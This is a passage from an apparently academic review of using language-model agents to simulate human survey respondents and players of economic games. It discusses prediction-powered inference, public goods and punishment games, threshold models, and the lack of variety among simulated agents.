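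Hullman and colleagues are more favourable to exploratory use, in which researchers try many designs on simulated respondents and test the most promising on people. But they don't think this is guaranteed to be more efficient. In Cui and colleagues' replications, the models reproduced up to 81% of main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. At those rates, a researcher who keeps every design with a significant simulated effect would keep about four fifths of the designs that would show an effect in people and about four fifths of those that wouldn't, so the proportion of effective designs would barely change.

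Ranking the designs by effect size may work better, though small effects remain difficult. Hullman and colleagues mention a study in which simulations got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both errors concerned smaller effects. They suggest that laboratories publish their simulated pilot results alongside the human ones, so that others can learn how far to trust such rankings. Human follow-up can reveal that a design the simulation ranked highly is bad, but it can't reveal that a design ranked last is good, because that design is never tested on people.

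### Combining people with predictions

For confirmatory work, Hullman and colleagues recommend collecting some human data and using them to correct the simulation. One way is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. To estimate a population's average answer, a researcher takes a small sample of people who have answered and a large sample who haven't, and has the model predict the answers of everyone in both. The estimate is

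average prediction in the large sample − average of (prediction − real answer) in the small sample

Suppose 200 people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and the researcher has the same kinds of background information on them and on 10,000 others. The model's predictions average 64 for the 10,000. For the 200, the predictions average 63 and the real ratings average 57, so the predictions are 6 points too high on average. The corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 64 − 6 = 58.

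The gain is in precision. The 95% interval extends on each side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / 200 + variance of the predictions / 10,000)

If real answers have a standard deviation of 20, predictions 16 and the model's errors 12, the interval is 58 ± 1.7. The 200 people alone would give 57 ± 2.8, and matching the precision of the combined estimate would take nearly 540 people.

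Those figures assume a correlation of 0.8 between predictions and real answers, which is generous. With a correlation of 0.3 the errors have a standard deviation of about 21.5, and the interval widens to ± 3.0, worse than ignoring the model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight, λ:

human average + λ × (average prediction in the large sample − average prediction in the small sample)

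A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human answers. The best weight is the covariance between predictions and answers, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the predictions, where n and N are the sizes of the small and large samples. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the best weight is about 0.37. The estimate becomes 57.4 ± 2.6, and the 10,000 predictions add about as much precision as surveying 19 more people would.

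The basic method doesn't assume that the model is accurate or unbiased, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists other conditions it must meet. Both samples must come from the same population. If the 200 people are students and the 10,000 are the general public, the method corrects for the model's errors about students, which may differ from its errors about the public. The model must not have learned from the 200 answers, because its errors on them would then be misleadingly small. The researcher also needs complete background information on everyone, so the 10,000 can't be invented personas.

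Adding model predictions to human data has so far improved precision only slightly. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) treat human participants as the gold standard and model predictions as potentially informative additions. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones and got at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Better models could increase the gain, but people's answers are partly unpredictable, even from their own earlier answers.

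Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's predictions can make experimental estimates more precise in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*. They gave GPT-5.4 very long profiles of individual participants in two experiments, each with 600 people. The experiments compared asking people to opt in with asking them to opt out, one for organ donation and the other for green energy. Adding the model's predictions to an ordinary regression can't make the estimate less precise in large samples, and here it reduced the variance by about 2% for organ donation and 14% for green energy. Using the predictions at full weight increased the variance by 36% and 8%.

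They also tried taking the model's predictions at face value, comparing each person's real answer with the model's prediction of what that person would have answered in the other condition. For green energy, the human data showed an effect of 0.25 but this method gave −0.20, so a researcher with only the second figure would have recommended the wrong default.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to calibrate a model, by estimating its bias reliably, would be just as happy using the human data alone. For surveys and ordinary experiments, the answer will often depend on the cost of recruiting another participant. Calibration is harder in studies of interacting groups, because the unit of observation is the whole group. The 70 facilitated discussions involved 350 people but produced only 70 counts of facts with which to correct a simulation. If the outcome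 is the polarization of a country, the human sample may be a single case, from which researchers can learn that a simulation was wrong but not how its errors vary.

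## Repeated games played by groups of agents

Economists have had people play a few simple group games dozens of times, so a simulation of one of these games can be compared with many human groups instead of a single case. The games also run for several rounds, so players can react to what the others did, which they can't do in a survey experiment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduces SILICA, a benchmark built around five kinds of game. Twelve open-weight models played them in 9,115 runs on a single consumer graphics card. Bin Tareaf posted the human benchmarks and the equivalence margins publicly about three hours before the first run. The first question is whether the agents play the ordinary games as people do, though SILICA also varies the prompts and the payoffs.

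### The public goods game

In SILICA's public goods game, four agents each receive 20 points per round for ten rounds. Each agent decides how many points to put into a common pool and keeps the rest. Every point in the pool then pays 0.4 points to each of the four, whoever put it there. An agent's earnings in a round are

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

Each contributed point produces 1.6 points for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. The contributor therefore loses 0.6 points whatever the others do. If all four agents contribute everything, each earns 32 points. If one keeps everything, that agent earns 44 and the other three earn 24 each. If nobody contributes, each earns 20.

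People start by contributing about half of what they have and contribute less as the game goes on. SILICA's human benchmark for the tenth round is 15%. A common explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute when others do, but a little less than the others. Suppose each player contributes 80% of what the others averaged in the previous round. If everyone starts by contributing 10 points, each player contributes 8 in the second round and about 1.3 in the tenth, even though no one planned to take advantage of the others.

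### Where the agents start and where they end

| Outcome | Human benchmark | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, contribution in round 1 | 50% of endowment | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, contribution in round 10 | 15% of endowment | 0 of 11 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, rate of cooperation | 20% to 50% | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum game, average offer | 40% of the sum | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game, average gift | 28% of the sum | 0 of 12 |

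(The twelfth model completed too few public goods runs to count.)

People's contributions tend to fall over the course of a public goods game, but seven of the eleven models ended the game contributing more than at the start, and three ended exactly where they began. Llama 3.1's contributions rose from 55% to 97%, and Gemma 2's from 50% to 99%. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions declined, starting at 15%, about where people finish, and falling to zero.

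The eight matches in the first round are weaker evidence than they seem. Half is an obvious choice on a scale from 0 to 20, and a program that always contributed 10 points would pass the test. Qwen3-14B behaved like such a program, contributing 50% in both the first and last rounds, with no variation between runs. Qwen2.5-7B contributed 40%, at the edge of the margin of ten percentage points, and passed only because the test treats the human average as exact, although that average has sampling error.

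In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Over ten rounds, ten of the twelve models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7% of the time, so all twelve fell outside the range of averages in human studies. Only three models cooperated less as the game went on, as people do.

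In the one-round ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The models' average offers ranged from 20 to 60 points. The dictator game is the same, except that the other agent can't refuse. Nearly every model missed the human average in both games. Both consist only of a starting point, so some of the mismatch must arise before any interaction. This counts against Bin Tareaf's conclusion that agreement with human data is limited to starting points.

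Larger models did not consistently behave more like people. In another of SILICA's games, each player requests between 11 and 20 points and gets a bonus for requesting exactly one point less than the opponent. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance between the models' choices and the human distribution fell from 0.637 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.062 for the largest. Final contributions to the public good also came closer to the human figure as the Qwen3 models grew, but among the older Qwen2.5 models they moved away from it, rising from 48% at 7 billion parameters to 79% at 14 billion.

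Bin Tareaf also put simple rule-based agents into the same games. In the public goods game, conditional cooperators' contributions fell from 48% to 7% of their endowment, within ten percentage points of the human benchmark at both the start and the end. A Roth–Erev learner, which chooses an action more often the higher its past payoffs, cooperated in 42% of the prisoner's dilemma rounds. That is within the human range, which every language model missed. But its contributions in the public goods game fell by only three percentage points. Neither rule is a general model of people, and the conditional-cooperation rule came from human experiments with public goods games. Still, if language-model agents are to explain the decline in contributions, they should reproduce it at least as well as a one-line rule does.

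### A human-like answer in an unlike game

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the same public goods game with Qwen2.5 models of six sizes under 360 combinations of settings. Teo compared the results with round-by-round records of 96 people in St. Gallen, whose contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The agents' contributions rose at every model size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. They fell under a few settings, but never as steeply as the human contributions.

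Teo then asked agents a single question about how much they would put in if the other three each put in a certain amount. For each extra token from the others, the largest model added between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens, depending on the sampling temperature. Human conditional cooperators add 0.5 to 0.7. The model's answer to the isolated question was therefore close to a human one, but the model still didn't reproduce the human decline.

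Teo's explanation is that an agent retrieves a fixed way of playing this type of game and doesn't revise its expectations between rounds. It may simply be that the slope alone doesn't determine where the group ends up. If everyone starts at 10 tokens, agents that contribute 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average stay at 10, because 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. Agents that contribute 1 token plus 0.6 times the others' average drop to 7, then to 5.2, and on towards 2.5. Both kinds of agent respond equally strongly to their partners, but the first would give 3 more tokens to a group of non-contributors. Repeated over ten rounds, that small difference is enough to keep the first group's contributions stable while the second group's collapse.

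### Costly punishment

In another version of the game, agents see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. In SILICA, each point spent removes 3 points from the target, and an agent can spend up to 10 points on each of the others. In Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's 2000 experiment, which supplies the human benchmark, this option raised contributions.

Among SILICA's agents, the option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Bin Tareaf looked for the reason in the transcripts. In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97% of runs, and the median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B,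 never bought punishment, and their contributions didn't change.

Bin Tareaf interprets the correlation as showing that agents use punishment readily but respond to being punished in the opposite way from people. The correlation could also arise because falling contributions provoke more punishment. Comparing individual agents' contributions just before and just after they were punished would help to distinguish these explanations. Four of the eleven models also ended the ordinary game at 97% or more, which left almost no room for punishment to improve the result, whereas human groups without punishment have plenty of room to rise.

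Teo found the same reversal against a different set of human data. Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but lowered the agents' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens at every model size. At three of the six sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment. People in some societies also punish generous contributors, and one explanation is revenge by free riders who were punished earlier. Revenge can't explain the agents' behaviour, because punishment received in one round hardly predicted punishment given in the next, and at two of the three sizes the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The largest model punished low contributors, as most people do. Teo treats all these results about who was punished as provisional because they changed with the wording of the prompt.

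Human behavior in these games varies more than a single benchmark suggests. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 7,100 people played under 360 conditions, in groups of 2 to 20 and for 1 to 30 rounds. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% in the first set of experiments and from 74% to 82% in the second. Its effect on group earnings, after the costs of punishing, ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of whether punishment raised or lowered earnings.

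Lower contributions under punishment run against the human average, but a simulation in which punishment always made groups richer would also be wrong. The 73% figure is a reason to be careful with the other benchmarks too, because those participants had no punishment option and still contributed far more, averaged over the whole game, than the half that SILICA's benchmark gives for the first round alone. High contributions that are unlike human behavior in one design may match it in another.

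### Newer models

We can't infer how frontier models behave from SILICA, because all its models were small enough for one graphics card and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. The only model trained specifically for reasoning completed a single public goods run. One person designed the benchmark, ran it and analysed the results, and no independent analyst checked the code.

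*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested more recent commercial models in a related game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a probability that the players know. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 36 units (0.9 × 40) when the risk is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. In the original human experiment, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

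GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. The fifth model, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more than its share. All except Luna also contributed at zero risk, when a contribution could benefit nobody. As in Teo's experiment, good answers to questions about the game didn't carry over into play. When asked separately which strategy earns more at a given risk, Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

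A high average contribution also did not always mean that a group reached its target. Qwen3-235B agents contributed close to a full share on average, but almost all of them contributed nothing in the last round, and their groups reached the target in only 2% of games.

These prompts did not give the agents a goal. Huynh and colleagues added an instruction that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered and kept the rest of the wording the same. At zero risk, Haiku's contributions then fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Both still contributed about 20 units at 10% risk. Luna was the only model whose response to risk came to resemble people's, with contributions of 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.

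These were the cheaper models that a company might use to run many agents, and the versions of Qwen and Grok had no reasoning mode. Stronger models may well play differently, though not necessarily more like people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and 38 games. Teo reports that the models' rates of cooperation differed by a factor of 48, and that their cooperation collapsed in the last round of games with a known end, where people only partly reduce theirs. Flagship models also differ from one another. *When Agents Lie* (2026) includes a weakest-link game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the member who does least. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 5 points every time and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62, so they can't both be close to how people would play.

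### Simulations that did follow the human course

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine open-weight models on a grid of 625 positions and continued with Llama 4, which came closest to the human data. Cooperation among the Llama 4 agents dropped early and then levelled off, as it had among people.

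The researchers chose the model for its fit on the grid, so that fit can't count as a prediction. A second network, in which some players had 2 neighbours and others up to 16, is a fairer test. Cooperation there was similar to cooperation on the grid. The human experiment had found the same, contrary to theoretical expectations.

The published averages allow another check. In some sessions, the connections changed every round, so nobody kept the same neighbours.

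| Average cooperation | Fixed neighbours | Changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| People, grid | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Agents, grid | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| People, uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% |
| Agents, uneven network | 31.4% | 36.1% |

People cooperated less when their neighbours kept changing. The agents did too on the grid, but on the uneven network they cooperated more when neighbours changed. All four agent averages are within about ten percentage points of the human averages, so comparing only the averages would overstate how well the simulation predicts the effect of a change in the rules. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for smaller models. Some occasionally came near the human trajectory, but none consistently matched both the level of cooperation and the response to changing partners.

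Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, got closer by changing the agents. They simulated an experiment in which people played a public goods game with new partners each round. In one condition, players could send gossip about a group member to that person's next partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone for a round. People's contributions fell in the basic game, fell more slowly with gossip, and rose when exclusion was possible.

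Here, Cross and colleagues first tried GPT-4o agents with personas and a step that prompted them to consider what others were thinking. Gossip raised the agents' contributions, but exclusion did not raise them further, and contributions did not decline in the basic game. The researchers then added a step that prompted each agent to think about maximizing its long-term earnings. Contributions now declined in the basic game, and exclusion raised them beyond the level with gossip alone. The agents now showed five of the six human effects, all except the decline under gossip. The researchers also tried a step about emotions, which made contributions rise in every condition.

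This result shows that GPT-4o agents can produce the human pattern. It is much weaker evidence that the agents would have predicted the pattern, because the researchers added components until it appeared, and they acknowledge that writing the prompts by hand allowed them to do this. However, the final version also reproduced an earlier experiment on punishment by bystanders.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, dealt with this problem by using different games to design and test the agents. They did this for three kinds of game, each with its own human data. For the public goods game, they used data from Alsobay and colleagues' experiments. A language model read the records of all participants in 366 games and rated each person on up to 30 features, such as a tendency to make promises. Na and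 colleagues gave simulated players these ratings and the behaviour that supported them, and looked for the feature that most improved the match between simulated and human games. They then tested that feature on 250 games with new participants and 40 new sets of rules.

The outcome was group efficiency, which is 0 if a group earns what it would with no contributions and 1 if it earns what it would with full contributions. The score for a simulation is

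100 × (D(uninformed) − D(simulation)) / (D(uninformed) − D(human))

where each D is an average distance from the observed human results. D(uninformed) belongs to a guess made without any knowledge of behaviour, and D(human) is the distance to expect between two groups of people playing the same games. A score of 100 therefore means that the simulation is as close as another human sample would be.

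Agents without a profile scored −1.0, no better than the uninformed guess. Agents given general-purpose personas, including descriptions based on detailed surveys, scored 18.6 at best. The best single feature was how sharply a person cuts contributions after others free-ride or otherwise behave badly. Agents given that feature scored 65.5 (95% interval, 37.6 to 68.1). Showing them every available feature did not clearly improve the score further.

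This is the strongest positive result so far, and it suggests why some simulations fail and others succeed. Agents that receive only the rules of a game aren't told how much the players care about money or how quickly they lose patience with free riders, so they fall back on some default, often half the endowment or an equal share of the target. That default can match people's first move, when they have nobody's behaviour to react to yet. After that, the outcome depends on how players react to each other, and the reaction that Na and colleagues found most useful is close to the one that makes simple conditional cooperators reproduce the human decline. Cross and colleagues' instruction to maximize earnings may also have supplied some of the missing information.

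However, different simulators may need different information. When Na and colleagues changed the models, other features worked best. How well a profile worked also depended on the kind of game it came from. A profile from the game of requesting 11 to 20 points scored −68.0 in the public goods game, far worse than no profile. The method can therefore simulate human behaviour under new rules of a familiar game, but researchers first need records of people playing something similar.

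Group efficiency also doesn't show how a group's contributions changed over time, since steady moderate contributions can earn the same total as an early burst followed by collapse. Alsobay and colleagues ran their games in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was available. Simulating both games in each pair with these profiles would show whether the agents reproduce the effect of punishment in each round, and whether they do so better than a conditional-cooperation rule.

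## Too little difference between agents

Na and colleagues' profiles made agents react to free riding as people do, and also made them differ from one another. Those differences can matter as much as the typical reaction. The agents in a simulated society often vary less than the people they represent, a problem called homogeneity.

### Two crowds with the same average

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd of 100 people in which each person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join a riot before they do. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each, everyone riots. Changing the threshold of 1 to 2 leaves one rioter, but raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. A simulation that gave all 100 people the average threshold would have the right average but predict no riot, because nobody would start one.

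The calculation behind this is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when r = F(r).

Granovetter found the same effect when thresholds followed a normal distribution with an average of 25, so the result doesn't depend on a carefully arranged row of thresholds. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 just beyond that point. Suppose the real standard deviation is 13, so that almost everyone riots. A simulation with the correct average but only 63% of the human spread, which is a realistic figure, has a standard deviation of 8.2. By the same formula, practically nobody in the simulation riots.

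Even with the right mix of people, outcomes vary by chance. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city with evenly spread thresholds, 37% of them contain nobody with a threshold of 0. Granovetter calculated that about half of such crowds would end with at most one rioter. It therefore takes many runs, and preferably many human groups, to tell whether a simulation differs from real behavior because its population is wrong or because of chance.

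### Where the sameness comes from

In most agent societies, every agent runs on the same weights, the numbers a model learned in training. The agents differ only in their prompts, their memories and the randomness in their word choice. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) tested agents in a game about withdrawing from a common resource, without trying to vary their personas. The same cooperative type accounted for 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all the Llama agents. Human experiments typically find about 30% free riders, although that figure comes from a different game.

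Training narrows the range of answers further. A model learns to assign high probability to whatever is common in its training text, which favours mainstream views. Developers then usually train it towards answers that human raters prefer. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, cite evidence that this second step makes a model's output considerably less varied, though they don't claim that it explains their own results. Wu and colleagues call the result an "average persona", meaning that the model produces typical behaviour and suppresses the variation around it.

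Assigning personas to agents can replace one average person with an average member of each group. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* that persona prompts exaggerate diversity between groups and neglect diversity within them. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) measured the loss of variety within groups, known as flattening, using a question about abortion from a large American election survey. More than 95% of members gave the same answer in 40% of the real demographic subgroups, and in 80% of the subgroups simulated with GPT-4 or the largest Llama model.

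### Measuring the missing variety

The simplest measure is the variance ratio, which is the variance of simulated answers divided by the variance of human answers to the same question. A ratio of 1 means equal spread. Some researchers instead report the ratio of standard deviations, which is the square root of the variance ratio, so a standard deviation ratio of 0.63 corresponds to a variance ratio of 0.40.

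Homogeneity is common but not universal. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found median standard-deviation ratios of 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 in three large datasets, but 0.99 in a fourth, a political survey.

A good overall ratio can also be misleading. Suchecki and Florès wrote personas for 14,000 real respondents from 28 countries in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed the person's country, nine circumstances such as age and income, and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person. A regression divided the variance of the answers into a part that the persona predicts and a remainder. The table scales the variances so that the total human variance is 1.

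| Variance of answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remainder | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variance is almost the same as the human total, but its simulated people vary too much between profiles and less than a third as much as they should within them. On whether children should learn obedience, the variance between profiles alone was larger than the entire variance among the real Europeans. Some of the variation among real people with the same profile is measurement error, which no simulation needs to reproduce. Even so, a society built from these simulated respondents would start with exaggerated differences between groups and rather similar members within each group.

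Variance doesn't show which answers are missing. The variation ratio, the measure in the abortion study, is the share of respondents who did *not* choose the most common answer. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) uses an effective number of answers:

N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share choosing each answer. N equals the number of options if people use them all equally, and 1 if everyone gives the same answer. Suchecki and Florès's question about interest in politics has four options, and their figures give an N of about 3.7 for people and 1.5 for GPT-5-mini, which answered "quite interested" 89% of the time. One in five people said they were not at all interested. Only one simulated answer in a thousand did.

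Wang and colleagues measure the distance between the human and simulated distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One form of it is Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the human share for each answer and q is the simulated share. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows quickly when an answer that people give is rare in the simulation. For GPT-5-mini's answers about political interest, the divergence is roughly 1.4, and about three quarters of that comes from the lack of uninterested people in the simulation.

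A simulation could score perfectly on all these measures even if the wrong agents gave the answers, because, as Ahn and colleagues point out, shuffling the answers to a question among the agents doesn't change the distribution of answers. Shuffling the thresholds wouldn't affect the riot in Granovetter's square, where everyone sees everyone else. It could affect a riot in a network, because the person with a threshold of 1 might no longer know the person who starts it.

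### Questions that similar agents can still answer

Wu and colleagues judge a simulation by comparing its average and variance with those of human data. If the average is right but the variance too low, they would still accept conclusions about the general pattern of group behaviour. They are warier of exact proportions and would not interpret individual agents' decisions. In the game they use as an example, players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the human peaks at 33, 50 and 66 but chose the numbers in between much less often than people do. If the average is wrong as well, we may learn nothing from the simulation about the people it represents.

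The more favourable case may be rare. Across the 15 questions in Suchecki and Florès's study, the average simulated answer was off by a mean of 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini.

Wu and colleagues suggest deciding how much variety a study needs by asking whether its question could still be answered if every agent behaved like the population average. They think similar agents may be enough to find out whether a market can settle at a stable price, which way average opinion moves, or what effect the shape of a network has by itself. In Schelling's model, the counters on the board segregate even though they all follow the same rule. Questions about inequality, polarization, tipping points or the influence of minorities need real variety among the agents.

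I think it is safer to ask whether the answer changes when the spread among agents does, because a question can remain answerable and get the wrong answer. If everyone in Granovetter's crowd is replaced with the average person, "Will there be a riot?" still has a clear answer, which is no. Wu and colleagues would class this as a tipping point and call for varied agents, but a researcher may be running the simulation to find out whether the crowd can tip. If everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the group's average opinion, the average stays the same however widely opinions vary. When people act only after enough others have acted, even the average outcome depends on the spread of their thresholds.

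Researchers often don't check whether their agents vary as much as people do. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies, of which 14 made some comparison with human behaviour. All 14 examined the average, and nine examined the variance, usually finding that the agents varied too little. Of the 21 studies, nine asked questions that depended heavily on variety, and only four of these checked both the average and the variance.

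### Richer personas

More detailed personas restore some real human variation. Ahn and colleagues measured how people's answers deviated from the average and how much of that deviation a model could predict. With an empty persona, GPT-4.1 predicted 0.10%. Demographic traits raised this to 2.19%, and a full record of the person's earlier survey answers raised it to 4.44%.

The possible gain is much larger. In a related dataset, where people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation around the average answers was stable. A simple regression on the personal records predicted 9.0% of the deviations in the first dataset, twice as much as GPT-4.1 did. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions, but its score shows that the records contain more information than GPT-4.1 extracted from them.

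*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) found that variance in responses rose as prompts included more information, but remained far below the human level. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, agents with real survey answers in their personas were more diverse than agents with only demographic traits. Only the agents with survey answers reproduced effects that depended on three factors at once.

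Suchecki and Florès's results suggest that added detail achieves so little because the models rely on whichever trait is closest in meaning to the question. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether government should reduce income differences, how much the persona valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in its answers. The same trait accounted for 14% among the real respondents, whose country mattered more. A longer persona therefore adds the differences a reader would expect from it, but few surprising ones.

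*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that agents with distinct personas may revert to generic behaviour when they interact, and that stronger instructions to stay in role can turn them into caricatures.

Wang and colleagues add each demographic trait directly to the model's internal activations instead of describing it in the prompt. They compute the average activation for, say, unemployed people, subtract the average over all employment categories, and add the difference plus random noise while the model answers. This brought answers to the World Values Survey closer to the human distributions. But two agents with the same traits get the same trait differences added, so they differ only through the noise and a randomly chosen prompt language. The test covered only survey answers, not interaction between agents.

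The best evidence about group outcomes comes from Na and colleagues' public goods games, where the right behavioural profile helped far more than general-purpose personas. The profiles changed both the agents' average reaction and its spread, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to variety. Giving every agent the average profile would separate the two effects.

### Higher temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among possible answers. If the model assigns answer *i* a score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

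pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

If a model chooses between two answers and gives one a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 lowers that probability to about 91%.

Temperature is easy to change, but changing it often has little effect. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), repeated runs at a temperature of 1 gave identical answers in some conditions, because nearly all the probability was already on one answer. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found that the level and spread of simulated answers hardly changed between temperatures of 0.2 and 1. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer every question three times for 1,000 of their personas. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the profiles left unexplained.

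When a higher temperature does widen the spread of responses, it only sometimes brings them closer to human data. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* found that it narrowed the gap between simulated and human choices in an experiment on ordering stock. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that lowering the temperature worsened the fit to surveys, so making agents very predictable is no safer. But *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that higher temperatures also produced many more invalid answers. And in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), raising the temperature above the default moved all three models further from the correlations between questionnaires that people show. We would expect this from noise, since independent random errors don't reproduce the correlations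 between a person's answers to different questions.

Some noise in agents' answers is realistic. In Ahn and colleagues' repeated survey, 39% of the variation around the average answers did not persist from one occasion to the next. Temperature can at best imitate that 39%. Anthis and colleagues encourage researchers to vary the temperature and test the results, which is sensible as long as researchers don't treat the added variance as if it came from additional people.

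Noise can still transform a group outcome. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaces Granovetter's fixed thresholds with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the number of participants approaches the threshold. If 100 people all have a threshold of 1, nobody starts without noise. At one of the noise levels used in the paper, about 45 people would act in the first step and nearly everyone in the second. If all 100 have a threshold of 49.5, the same noise gives only about a 1 in 200 chance per step that anyone acts. Adding randomness can therefore lead nearly everyone to act or almost nobody, regardless of how much people in the real crowd differ.

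*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) shows how this works with 1,000 agents that all ran on one small Mistral model. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. If an agent has a 30% chance of sharing each time it learns that another contact has shared, then 30% of agents share after one contact, another 21% after two and another 15% after three, as if each had its own fixed threshold. Such populations can tip suddenly even without personas. But these agents have no lasting differences, so an early sharer of one post is no more likely than the others to share the next one early. The paper doesn't compare its results with human cascades, so the distribution of these implied thresholds describes Mistral and may not match people's.

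### Several base models

Another remedy is to run different agents on different models. This adds lasting differences, but they are differences between products rather than people. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, models' ratings of social emotions correlated 0.72 with one another on average and only 0.47 with people's. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared 50 models on 1,310 questionnaire items. Asking the models to answer as a human reduced the variance between them by about 61% compared with a neutral prompt. Social simulations depend on this instruction, so they lose much of the variety that a mixture of models could supply.

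Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, tested a group outcome. They built a social network from up to four models at a time and rotated which model ran each persona. With two models in the network, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variance in how many comments an agent's posts received, and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b drew the most comments almost regardless of persona.

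The study had no human benchmark and took its personas from AI agents on Moltbook. That is a strength in a study of mixed AI populations, but in a simulation of people it would mean that popularity depended heavily on a characteristic no human has.

### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen data, can restore the amount of variation. In one of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons, training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the median spread from 63% of the human level to 93%. Fine-tuning doesn't always work, since the dataset with a ratio of 0.49 used a model that researchers had already fine-tuned on 170 other experiments.

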